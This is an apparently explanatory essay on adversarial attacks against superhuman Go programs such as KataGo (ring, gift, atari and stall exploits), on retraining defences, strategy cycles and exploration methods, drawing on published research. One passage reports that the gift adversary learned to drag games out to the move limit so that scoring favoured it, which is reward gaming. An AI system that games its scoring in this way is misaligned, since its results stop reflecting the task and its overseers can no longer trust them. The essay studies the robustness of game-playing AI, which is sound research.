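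Convergence can also be very slow. Researchers measure progress by the gap, the total that the two players could still gain by switching to best responses. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, a rate at which halving it takes four times as many rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), by Daskalakis and Pan, disproved this for cases where ties between equally good responses are broken in the worst possible way. Yuanhao Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives a game with ten options per player and no ties after the first round in which the gap shrinks only as 1/t^(1/3).

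Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap after t rounds shrinks as 1/t^(1/k). At k = 8, each player has 76 options, and halving the gap takes 2^8 = 256 times as many rounds.

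These games are artificial, and fictitious play may do much better in others. But the general guarantee is of little use for Go. The classical upper bound shrinks as 1/t^(1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of strategies available to the two players. With ten strategies each, the exponent is 1/18, so halving the bound takes 262,144 times as many rounds. A complete strategy for Go specifies a reply in every position, so m and n are vastly larger.

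### Cycles among strategies

Self-play works best when beating the latest version of a program also means beating the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make this assumption precise. If φ(v, w) is the expected result of player v against player w, they show that one can always write it as

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

Here f is a rating, and c is a cyclic part that averages to zero for each player over the whole population. If c is zero everywhere, any improvement against one opponent is an improvement against all. If c is large, self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall.

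The disc game is a simple example of how self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Each strategy is a point in a disc of radius 1, and strategy v scores φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against strategy w. If a learner starts at (1, 0) and always switches to the best response to its current strategy, it moves to (0, −1), then (−1, 0), then (0, 1), and returns to (1, 0) on the fourth step, even though each new strategy scores the maximum of 1 against the one before.

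The same formula shows how a rating can hide an exploit. Suppose that in a pool of three players, KataGo beats a human amateur, the amateur beats the ring adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Each player wins one pairing and loses one, so all three have the same average, and their results are entirely cyclic. If 97 ordinary players who lose to KataGo join the pool, KataGo's average rises to 97/99, or 0.98, and its loss to the adversary barely affects that figure.

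Balduzzi and colleagues say that such cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, but perfect-information games have them too. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on one half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. The players then look up in a fixed table which of them should lose, and that player loses on purpose, for instance by resigning. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a huge cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so we can learn little about strong players from the proof.

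Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games have most of their cycles at middling levels of skill and fewer near the top and bottom, a distribution shaped like a spinning top. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so they could only sample them. For Go and several other games, they generated about 1,000 players each from ordinary search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. For the video game StarCraft II, they used players from AlphaStar, a learning system. The results had the predicted shape, but the Go experiment used a 3×3 board. Even there, the strongest players varied somewhat in style.

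KataGo beats human players, human players beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that cycles shrink with skill, which would leave few around a superhuman program. The cycle clearly contradicts the strictest version of that idea, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. A cycle cannot cross such layers, so KataGo would have to be in the same layer as a player of beginner's strength.

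Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version of the hypothesis, which compares groups of strategies instead of individual ones. The Go result does not refute this version, because a group can be stronger overall even if one of its members loses to a specialist from a weaker group. Cycles must also disappear at the top, since nobody can beat a player that secures the minimax value in both colours, and KataGo may be much further from that point than its rating suggests. Still, after the Go result, the hypothesis offers little practical reassurance. The players in the Go sample came from general search programs, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that does so.

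### Poker and Stratego

An optimal poker player has to mix bluffs with bets on strong hands in the right proportion. In a simplified last round, a player holds either a certain winner or a worthless hand and bets the size of the pot. By calling, the opponent risks one pot to win two. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling gains 2 × 1/3 of a pot on average and loses 1 × 2/3, so calling and folding are equally good. With fewer bluffs the opponent should always fold, and with more, always call.

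Hidden information also makes a position harder to analyse. The value of a Go position does not depend on how the players reached it, but in poker a program can't work out the best play from the visible cards alone. It also has to consider how each player bets, because a bet is weaker evidence of a strong hand when it comes from someone who often bluffs.

Poker researchers therefore developed methods that aim for an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver's program has two neural networks. One learns a best response to the other players' past behavior, and the other learns to imitate the average of the program's past best responses. When the program plays, it uses the best-response network 10% of the time and the imitation network the rest of the time.

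In Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, while a standard method that learns a deterministic strategy did not converge. The first method also failed to converge when it stored only a recent window of the program's own behaviour. AlphaZero-type programs also train on a recent window, but the result does not carry over directly because Go does not require an average strategy.

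Other equilibrium methods have scaled much further. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts each choice according to how much better the alternatives would have done, produced programs that beat professional poker players. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which the players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Wang and colleagues put Stratego's game tree at 10^175 times the size of Go's. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium by penalising large departures from a reference strategy, which keeps the learning from cycling through the same strategies.

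In games with hidden information, a program has to mix its actions at some decisions, but this doesn't guarantee that it will see a wide range of situations. An equilibrium player may never make certain bets with certain hands, and the situations after those bets can be as unfamiliar to it as a ring of stones is to a Go program. Much of the protection against exploitation comes from training methods that look for best responses and retain old strategies. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying such methods in Go, along with training against a population of opponents.

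Ordinary self-play can fail when information is hidden. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning program, A2C, on Leduc poker. Its exploitability was 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a random player (both figures are half the two-player totals in the paper). The training was short, and the researchers had no reason to expect A2C to do well, but they also report that a simple search method could exploit a surprising number of winners of the main computer poker competition. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, where players cannot see the whole map. Tseng and colleagues cite earlier attacks on simulated humanoids trained by self-play for contests in which both sides move at once.

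Perfect information is therefore at most part of the cause. It removes one pressure towards varied play, but self-play also leaves weaknesses in games with hidden information, where that pressure exists. None of these experiments measured how much perfect information contributes, which would require training the same system on versions of a game with and without hidden information, and then training an adversary against each.

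## Why retraining stops one exploit and leaves others

If self-play rarely reaches the positions that expose a weakness, the obvious remedy is to start some training games from those positions. David Wu began doing this with KataGo in December 2022, after the researchers told him about the ring attack. The researchers later attacked three of the repaired networks, and Tseng and colleagues also trained a more heavily defended network of their own. Each repair largely stopped the attack that prompted it, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

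### Seeded games in KataGo's training

A seeded game starts from a chosen position, and both sides are copies of KataGo playing to win. Wu wrote the first starting positions by hand. He modelled them on the original adversary's games, so a ring attack was already under way when play began. These games made up 0.08% of self-play. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The project added those too, and seeded games' share of self-play grew to a few tenths of a percent.

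The share is small, but Wu estimates that large, unsafe rings appear in fewer than one in a thousand games of normal play. If that is right, even the first seeded games raised the number of games with such a ring by at least 80%.

Retraining worked against the original adversary, but slowly. KataGo trained for about a billion steps between December 2022 and May 2023, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million of them. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

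The researchers then continued training the adversary against the repaired network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The second win rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 33%. The new attack still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

By December 2023, KataGo had received about three times as much of this training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues attacked it with a "continuous adversary", which had trained for several months against each new KataGo network as it came out. This adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The original adversary had varied the stones inside its rings, but this one built almost the same shape every time. They suspect that the seeded games had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to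 be more exact.

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found this attack hard to copy. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, reports that Pelrine failed more than 20 times against KataGo with 512 visits. The successful attempt used a move that threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the string but still did not save the ring.

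In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to the training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. This repair was faster than the first one.

Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of games when that network used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped. They named it the big adversary because its rings are larger and more oblong. Pelrine reproduced this attack on the third attempt, against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. So the later attack was easier to carry out, at least for a person, than the one Wu had just defended against.

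### The gift exploit

One adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, although the network is already superhuman at 64. Tseng and colleagues call its method the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

Suppose KataGo plays White and has one stone inside the eye space of a black group that is otherwise dead.

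1. White adds a second stone next to the first.
2. Black captures both stones by playing one stone of its own.
3. White wants to capture that black stone in return. This would leave White with one stone in the space again, so the whole board would look exactly as it did before step 1. The stricter form of superko makes the move illegal.
4. White has to play somewhere else, and Black uses the next turn to complete a second eye. The dead group is now permanently safe.

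The sequence depends on which superko rule is in force. The looser form, which also considers whose turn it is, would allow the recapture in step 3, because it was White's turn before step 1 and would be Black's after the recapture. Even then, White would gain nothing from giving up the stones.

*Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered a gift of two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 263, the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a second one on the left at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

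Wu points out that the choice of superko rule makes no difference to the correct move in well over 99.9% of positions. The shape is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order, and the gift then does no harm. The network's raw predictions for the dangerous positions did not change when Wu switched the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and has not learned the exception. KataGo did not lack the information, since it had trained with superko and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

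Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, commented on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, suggesting that the attack might instead delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. Wu replied that this does not fit the gift attack, because the whole mistake takes only two or three moves, and that the policy and value outputs both misjudge it.

The effect of search supports Wu's explanation. The gift adversary's win rate drops steeply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits, as expected if the refutation is only a few moves away. Pelrine could carry out the attack against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack seems difficult because KataGo must search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the reply. A ring attack, by contrast, works better the less KataGo searches the area.

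The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 KataGo network or the vision transformer, even when those networks had only four visits. But older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions from this attack when Wu tested them. The adversary had probably learned how to lead one particular network into positions that KataGo networks had long misjudged. Wu's February 2024 update also included positions from this attack, and the adversary then lost all of about 200 games against the May 2024 network.

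### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding depends on people to collect suitable positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried iterated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original ring adversary as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new victim.

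During training, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This was more than 200 times the share of seeded games Wu had started with, and it slightly reduced the victim's ordinary strength. The games against the adversary supplied only about 10% of the training data for moves, because the victim learned only from its own moves in them.

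Every victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. In the first round, this took only 14 of the 61 GPU-days of training. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play poorly by normal standards, and they remained weak with very little search. At eight visits, the last round's victim won 49% of its games against the latest adversary early in the round and 74% at the end.

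This last victim beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds, as well as the original one. Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against it for 1,005 GPU-days. The new adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but of different kinds. The first led the victim to form a ring that had an eye and surrounded a small living group. The second built a very large inner group. In rounds four to six, the adversaries first claimed an area and then let the victim invade it, and the invading stones closed the ring. In rounds seven and eight, they built inner groups with kos, shapes in which the two players can keep recapturing single stones. The ninth settled on a small diamond.

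These differences hardly matter to a person. Someone who knows the trick can stop every version of the attack by capturing the inner group before the ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could choose the right defence practically every time.

### Attackers who meet only the finished network

Tseng and colleagues had trained the nine adversaries alongside their victims, which a real attacker would not do. They therefore trained two more against the last victim alone.

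The first started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered ring attacks, but still found one. Tseng and colleagues call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, open to immediate capture. It induces the victim to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It normally connects them reliably, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player connects on the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

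The atari adversary won 81% of games when its opponent searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where its training stopped making progress. The adversary itself searched with 600 visits, but this slight advantage over 512 does not explain all its wins there, since it still won 13% of games with no search at all.

The second adversary's training started from the finished original adversary. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The researchers call it the stall adversary because it begins by passing several times. When it plays Black and passes on an empty board, the victim could win immediately by passing too, because White has komi, but a KataGo setting that discourages passing prevents the victim from doing so. With the setting switched off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained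 under those conditions would have found some other ring attack.

Despite these two results, the last victim is not safe when it searches deeply, because the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Progress in this kind of training is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues cannot say whether the atari adversary would have done the same with more training.

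### What attack and defence cost

The table gives two measures of how much training each attack took. "Further training" counts only the training added to the earlier adversary from which the new one started. The next column gives the adversary's total training, including that of its predecessors, as a share of the computation used to train the network it attacked. The last three columns give the adversary's win rate when KataGo uses different numbers of visits.

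| Network attacked | Adversary | Further training (GPU-days) | All training, as a share | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | retrained original | 1,155 | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | continuous | 1,098 | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | big | 293 | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Last of nine rounds | ninth | 1,005 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
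| Last of nine rounds | atari | 1,237 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Last of nine rounds | stall | 211 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

These attacks take much less computation than building a strong Go program, and less still when the attacker already has an adversary to train further. The further training of the big adversary took 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network.

In the 26% figure for the ninth adversary, Tseng and colleagues count the compute used to train the original adversary and its first eight successors as part of the victim's training compute, because the defence needed those adversaries. If we count only the victim's own training, the share is 33%.

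Attacks took much more computation than repairs. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the victims 282, a ratio of roughly 18 to 1. Without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, the ratio is about 15 to 1. In round four, the victim needed 8 GPU-days and the adversary 1,195, although Tseng and colleagues think they wasted 420 GPU-days in that round by having the adversary practise against unsuitable opponents.

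Training against a known attack takes little effort, so a defender spends most of the effort finding attacks to train on. But an attacker needs only one attack that works and can look for it after the defender has finished training.

Finding attacks also takes human supervision. At one stage, the gift adversary learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the move limit. The software then scored the unfinished position, which could favour the adversary even if it would have lost with further play. The share of such games fell from 59% to 22% after the researchers began counting them as losses. It reached zero only after they made the penalty worse than the heaviest normal defeat.

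A defender could also let the program search more. Tseng and colleagues compared the extra search KataGo needs to beat the adversaries with the extra search it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. KataGo needs more to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat the copy. The gift and atari adversaries take much less extra search to beat.

### Forgetting and failing to generalise

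A retrained network could still lose to an attack for two reasons. It might forget old defences while learning new ones, which would let attackers keep returning to old methods. Or it might remember every defence but fail to apply what it has learned to a new variant of an attack.

To test whether forgetting was the main problem, Tseng and colleagues played the adversary of every round against the victim of every round. With 16 or more visits, a victim usually beat every adversary that predated its own training. Each adversary usually beat the victim it had trained against and all earlier victims. *Beyond the Board* draws the same conclusion, that each victim resists every earlier adversary but not a new one. If forgetting were the main problem, the last victim would have lost to some of the early adversaries.

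This victim had little opportunity to forget, because its training window was large enough to keep every game from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues did not plan this, but they think it probably helped. The experiment therefore shows that exploits can return without any forgetting, though a network with a shorter window might also forget. Timbers and colleagues suspected similar forgetting when their Go program passed in a lost position.

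Most of the weaknesses exploited after retraining seem to have been there all along, contrary to Gwern's 2023 suggestion that retraining merely moves the weakness around. If each repair closed one hole and opened another, a new adversary should do badly against older victims, because their weaknesses would lie elsewhere. But the ninth adversary beat every earlier victim, even at 4,096 visits. The big adversary also beat older KataGo networks. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the 27% won by the continuous adversary, which had trained specifically against networks of that period. Wu's check of the gift positions also supports this conclusion.

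Repairs can create new weaknesses. The patch that forbade KataGo to pass created them in seki positions, though it was a hand-written rule rather than retraining. Gwern had also suspected convolution, but withdrew that guess after the researchers beat the vision transformer. The balloon is still a fair description for someone defending a program, since each repair leads to another successful attack.

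### Too many kinds of ring

Wu's explanation is that there are many kinds of ring and that KataGo learns too little about one kind from another. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. Its stones may be firmly or loosely connected. The inner group may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. Kos may be involved, some liberties may need preparation before the opponent can fill them, and there may be a second ring inside the first. These choices give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations, before counting differences in the ring's size or in each group's number of liberties.

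Ordinary capturing races in Go are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals, but self-play produces so many of them that KataGo learns to judge them fairly well. Wu thinks little of this knowledge carries over to rings, and rings are too rare for the network to learn them separately. An adversary then finds one or two of the resulting errors more or less by chance, and doesn't need to find others once it is winning. He therefore advises against reading much into the particular kind of ring an adversary uses.

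Tseng and colleagues think the small number of attacks used in training matters more. Because they could defend against any fixed attack with little computation, they think that training on enough different attacks might protect a Go program completely. The main obstacle would then be the computation needed to produce the attacks, and they suggest looking for faster ways to find them.

The two explanations are compatible. The number of attacks the collection would need depends on how much the network learns from each one about the others. A few dozen might be enough if every repair covered a broad family of rings, but even several hundred could leave gaps if each repair covered only the rings most similar to the one used in the attack.

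The training showed some signs of generalising. The victims of the nine rounds never met the continuous adversary, yet they defended better against it after each of the first four rounds. They then stopped improving, and the last victim lost only 5% of its games to it. The December 2023 network defended much worse against the ninth adversary, which won 66% of their games when the network used 256 visits and 36% when it used 4,096. Perhaps the nine rounds covered a wider range of rings than Wu's selected positions did, but the continuous adversary may also be easier to stop because it relies on a single shape.

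The experiments do not show how fast the protection grows, because the budgets for attacking victims from different rounds were unequal, ranging from 238 to 1,195 GPU-days. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims once these had 16 or more visits. The ninth adversary later beat the same victims, so the earlier results did not show that the defence was working. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker adversaries had probably become stuck improving the first attack that partly worked.

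The details of Wu's explanation don't seem settled to me, but the broad claim of poor generalisation has the best support.

The same defence would stop all nine kinds of ring, and a beginner can learn it from a short explanation, but the victims had to learn to stop each kind almost separately.

### Evidence since 2024

The May 2024 network seems to be the latest version of KataGo with a published test against a specially trained adversary. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required extra work on their software. We therefore don't know how well the current networks would resist a new adversary. Earlier repairs give little reason for confidence, although the programs have had more than two years of further training.

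In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Ke said researchers had used a very weak program to defeat a strong one, and people then found that they could do it too. The person plays messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said this works even when the program receives nine handicap stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

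The description fits the ring attack, including Pelrine's win against a bot with nine stones. But the report doesn't name a current program or include a game record or search settings, so it is a player's claim, and we can't tell from it whether the newest KataGo networks are vulnerable. Nobody outside DeepMind can check the remark about AlphaGo, because the company never released the program.

A recent chess experiment shows the difference between a narrow repair and a general one more directly, because the repairs are in readable code. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess against a weakened Stockfish and write programs and notes for their own later use. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the models could improve only through these files, which they could revise after each set of training games. The researchers then tested the result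 in separate games that the models never reviewed.

One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote its own chess engine. In one training game the engine moved its queen to g4 on the third move, a mistake worth slightly more than a pawn, and lost. The model added an instruction not to play that move in that exact position. When the same position came up in a test game two rounds later, the engine played a sound knight move instead. When Singh and colleagues deleted the instruction, later versions of the engine played the queen move again. The repair therefore did not help the engine in even slightly different positions.

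The same engine also has a much more general repair. It rejects any move that would let its opponent checkmate it on the next turn, unless it has no alternative. The rule applies in every position, including ones unlike any the engine has seen. Nobody can write the corresponding rule about rings directly into KataGo's network. The network has to learn it from examples, and so far it has learned something closer to a long list of separate cases.

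Even a general rule helps only if the program applies it. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model in the same experiment, kept adding notes and checks against capturing a pawn on e5 with its knight too early. But its list of prepared opening moves supplied the move before the checks could run. In the last round it made the capture again, which worsened its position by more than two and a half pawns, and it lost the game.

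## What it costs to force a system off its preferred lines

KataGo learns about rings almost one kind at a time, and few of them arise when it plays its preferred moves. Its developers could make it play other moves in training or in real games, but a bad move does much more harm in a real game, because it can lose the game. In training, it wastes a little computation, and the network may learn something from it.

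### Noise, forced visits and random openings

The easiest way to vary training games is to increase the randomness AlphaZero already has, by adding more noise at the root of the search or raising the temperature when it picks a move. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) explains why this soon does harm. The value network learns from games in which both sides sometimes make random mistakes, so it learns how positions turn out between weaker players. If a random blunder loses a won position in one game out of ten, 10% of that position's labels are wrong. Similarly, the policy network learns to copy visit counts that the noise has distorted.

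AlphaZero therefore keeps the noise moderate and samples its moves only near the start of the game, which leaves less variety in later positions. In Trudeau and Bowling's Connect Four runs, AlphaZero sampled its first ten moves, and the curve showing the number of different positions visited at each depth bends downward at exactly that point.

KataGo guarantees each root move a minimum number of visits, then subtracts the forced visits that proved unhelpful so that its network does not learn to copy the exploration. To decide which to subtract, it compares each move's search score (average value plus bonus) with that of the most visited move. Under Wu's rule, KataGo keeps subtracting a move's forced visits as long as that move's score stays below the score of the most visited move.

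Suppose a search of 800 visits has given 600 to a favourite with a probability of 60% and a value of 0.10. With Wu's constant of 1.1, the favourite's score is

0.10 + 1.1 × 0.6 × √800 / 601 = 0.13.

Another move has a probability of 2%, six visits and a value of −0.20. With one visit left, its score would be −0.20 + 1.1 × 0.02 × √800 / 2 = 0.11. This is still below 0.13, so KataGo removes five of the six visits. It then removes the sixth, because it discards any move that the subtraction leaves with a single visit. If the move's value had been 0.10, its score with all six visits would have been 0.19, and KataGo would have kept them all.

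KataGo also limits exploration to a quarter of its turns. On those turns, it runs a full search of 600 to 1,000 visits with noise and stores the position for training. On the rest, it searches only 100 to 200 visits, without noise, and stores nothing. The shorter searches let it finish more games, which gives the value network more results to learn from.

Wu tested these methods by leaving them out of training runs of about two days. Without forced visits and their subtraction, KataGo ended 53 Elo points weaker and needed about 25% more training to reach the same level. Without the mixture of full and short searches, it ended 87 points weaker. This kind of exploration therefore made KataGo stronger in ordinary play. Wu removed forced visits and the subtraction together, so we don't know how much each contributes.

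KataGo varies its openings too. On the full board, it plays an average of 14 opening moves straight from the policy network. In 5% of games, it also picks three to ten random moves at an early point, has the network evaluate each once, plays the best of them and adjusts komi to make the game fair again. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move and searches the result, so that the training data include some replies to moves it would not normally play. Wu added these methods mainly to help KataGo analyse amateur games and play under unusual conditions, and expects them to have little effect on strength. When Trudeau and Bowling gave AlphaZero the same random openings and alternative moves in Connect Four, it learned only slightly faster.

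These measures don't take a game far from the program's usual play. An alternative move changes one or two turns, and then both sides return to their preferred moves. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, takes more than a hundred moves to set up.

### Starting from the middle of the game

A program can skip the many moves that lead to a later position by starting its games there. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, stores positions in an archive and starts many self-play games from one picked uniformly at random. They tested archives of positions from the program's own games, and archives of positions that its search had examined, including some that never arose in a game. An archive can hold several copies of a position, so common positions are picked more often.

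Games that start from later positions are also shorter, so the program gets more results for the same amount of play. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished at least 147 games per training step, compared with AlphaZero's 75. A third of the way through training, its versions won 75–80% of their games against AlphaZero, and by the end they won 64–67%. Their value networks were more accurate than AlphaZero's even in games from the empty board, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on.

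Go-Exploit saw fewer different opening positions than AlphaZero. It also improved learning speed more than final strength. Trudeau and Bowling found that both methods ended with similar win rates against a conventional search program on the 9×9 board.

Most stored positions have little left to teach a program that already plays them well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore choose positions in which the program's own evaluation turned out to be wrong. If a game ends at time T with result z, the regret of the position at time t is

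R(s_t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ_{i=t}^{T} (V(s_i) − z)²,

where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at time i. This is roughly the average squared error from that position to the end of the game. If values run from −1 to 1 and the program rates its position at 0.8 throughout but loses, the regret is about (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24. If it wins, the regret is about 0.04.

The program can calculate regret only for positions from finished games. Tsai and colleagues therefore added a network output that ranks positions by their likely regret, including positions reached only during search. After each game, the top-ranked position can replace the lowest-regret entry in a buffer of 100 positions. Half of all self-play games start from a position in the buffer. The chance of picking a position is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret of another is picked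 1,024 times as often. As the program learns to handle a position, its regret falls and harder positions replace it. In 9×9 Go, the average regret was 0.655 when positions entered the buffer and 0.296 when they left.

The table gives win rates against established programs: KataGo in Go, a search program from the Ludii game system in Othello, and MoHex in Hex. In the last row, all three methods started from a network that already beat KataGo in 69.3% of games.

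| Game | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| 9×9 Go, from a strong network | 70.2% | 69.2% | 78.2% |

In the first three experiments, the regret-guided program finished an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was thus slightly below AlphaZero on this measure, despite its better results in the first three rows of the table. Tsai and colleagues suggest that random selection works early on, when the program can learn from nearly every position, but becomes wasteful later. The results for the strong network support this. It had taken about 1,060 GPU-hours to train, and only the regret-guided method improved it in about 100 more.

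The extra outputs made each round of training 25% slower with the smallest network, but only about 3% slower with the larger one used in the last row. Tsai and colleagues gave each method the same number of positions instead of the same time, which makes their method look somewhat better than it should in the first three rows but hardly affects the last.

Neither experiment trained an adversary against the finished programs, so they measured strength but not exploitability. Regret may also fail to uncover something like the ring weakness. If both copies of a program miss a capture, the game ends as they predicted, and the regret is low. The position would stand out only if the attacking copy happened to find the capture. The seeded games in KataGo's training don't depend on that chance, but someone has to discover the weakness before choosing the positions.

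### KataGo on the 9×9 board

KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a larger attempt to widen a strong program's experience. The project took a network from KataGo's main training and trained it further on 9×9 games, using three powerful GPUs for several months. The starting positions came from many sources, including:

- known blind spots that people had picked out by hand;
- an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to build an opening book;
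- games by human players and by top programs;
- games in which one copy of KataGo had far more computation than the other.

In some fast test games from varied openings, the new network was up to 200 Elo points stronger on 9×9 than KataGo's main networks. This figure depends heavily on the openings and the amount of search, because near-perfect programs draw most of their games and may form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, depending on which openings each has learned.

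As a result, the network's evaluations on the full board became less accurate, and it seems to have forgotten some important joseki, the standard sequences for playing in a corner. Even on 9×9, according to KataGo's release notes, it will probably play a small proportion of variations worse than the main networks, because its blind spots are different.

According to the notes, the loss came partly from the network reusing its capacity for the smaller board. This is plausible, but the example doesn't show that the network had run out of capacity. It had trained for months with almost no games on other board sizes, and a larger network might have forgotten as much.

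KataGo's 9×9 opening books, which store a tree of openings with an evaluation for every move, show how further exploration affects lines that the program has already studied. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition with about 70% more data than the 2024 edition. Most of the lines that the old books considered drawn have stayed drawn, and many inferior moves now look more clearly bad. Some evaluations deep in the tree have flipped, and one move that used to look noticeably worse may be a draw. The update reports no known case in which further analysis refuted a major opening line.

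The extra work therefore had little effect on the moves KataGo prefers and more on its judgement of side lines. An opponent looking for errors would want to know about those side lines. The stability of the main lines is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an independent check would be, because KataGo produced the evaluations in both editions and could have repeated the same mistake.

### Training against a population

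Developers can also vary the opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build up a population of players in rounds:

1. The players in the population play each other, and the program records the results.
2. It uses the results to calculate a mixture of players that is hard to exploit within the population.
3. It trains a new player to score as well as possible against that mixture.
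4. The new player joins the population, and the process repeats.

A player that wins with a strange strategy stays in the population, so later players have to cope with it. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, with a related method called a league. Some players in the league trained specifically to find weaknesses in others, and the main players trained against them and against older versions. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players.

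Tseng and colleagues did not test either method in Go, but their figures give an idea of how much compute a population would need. The nine adversaries in their repeated rounds of attack and defence took 5,114 GPU-days, or 568 each on average. At that rate, 100 adversaries would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,500 they estimate for the whole training of KataGo's May 2024 network. The games between players would take little compute by comparison. A hundred players form 4,950 pairs, so 50 games per pair would come to about 250,000.

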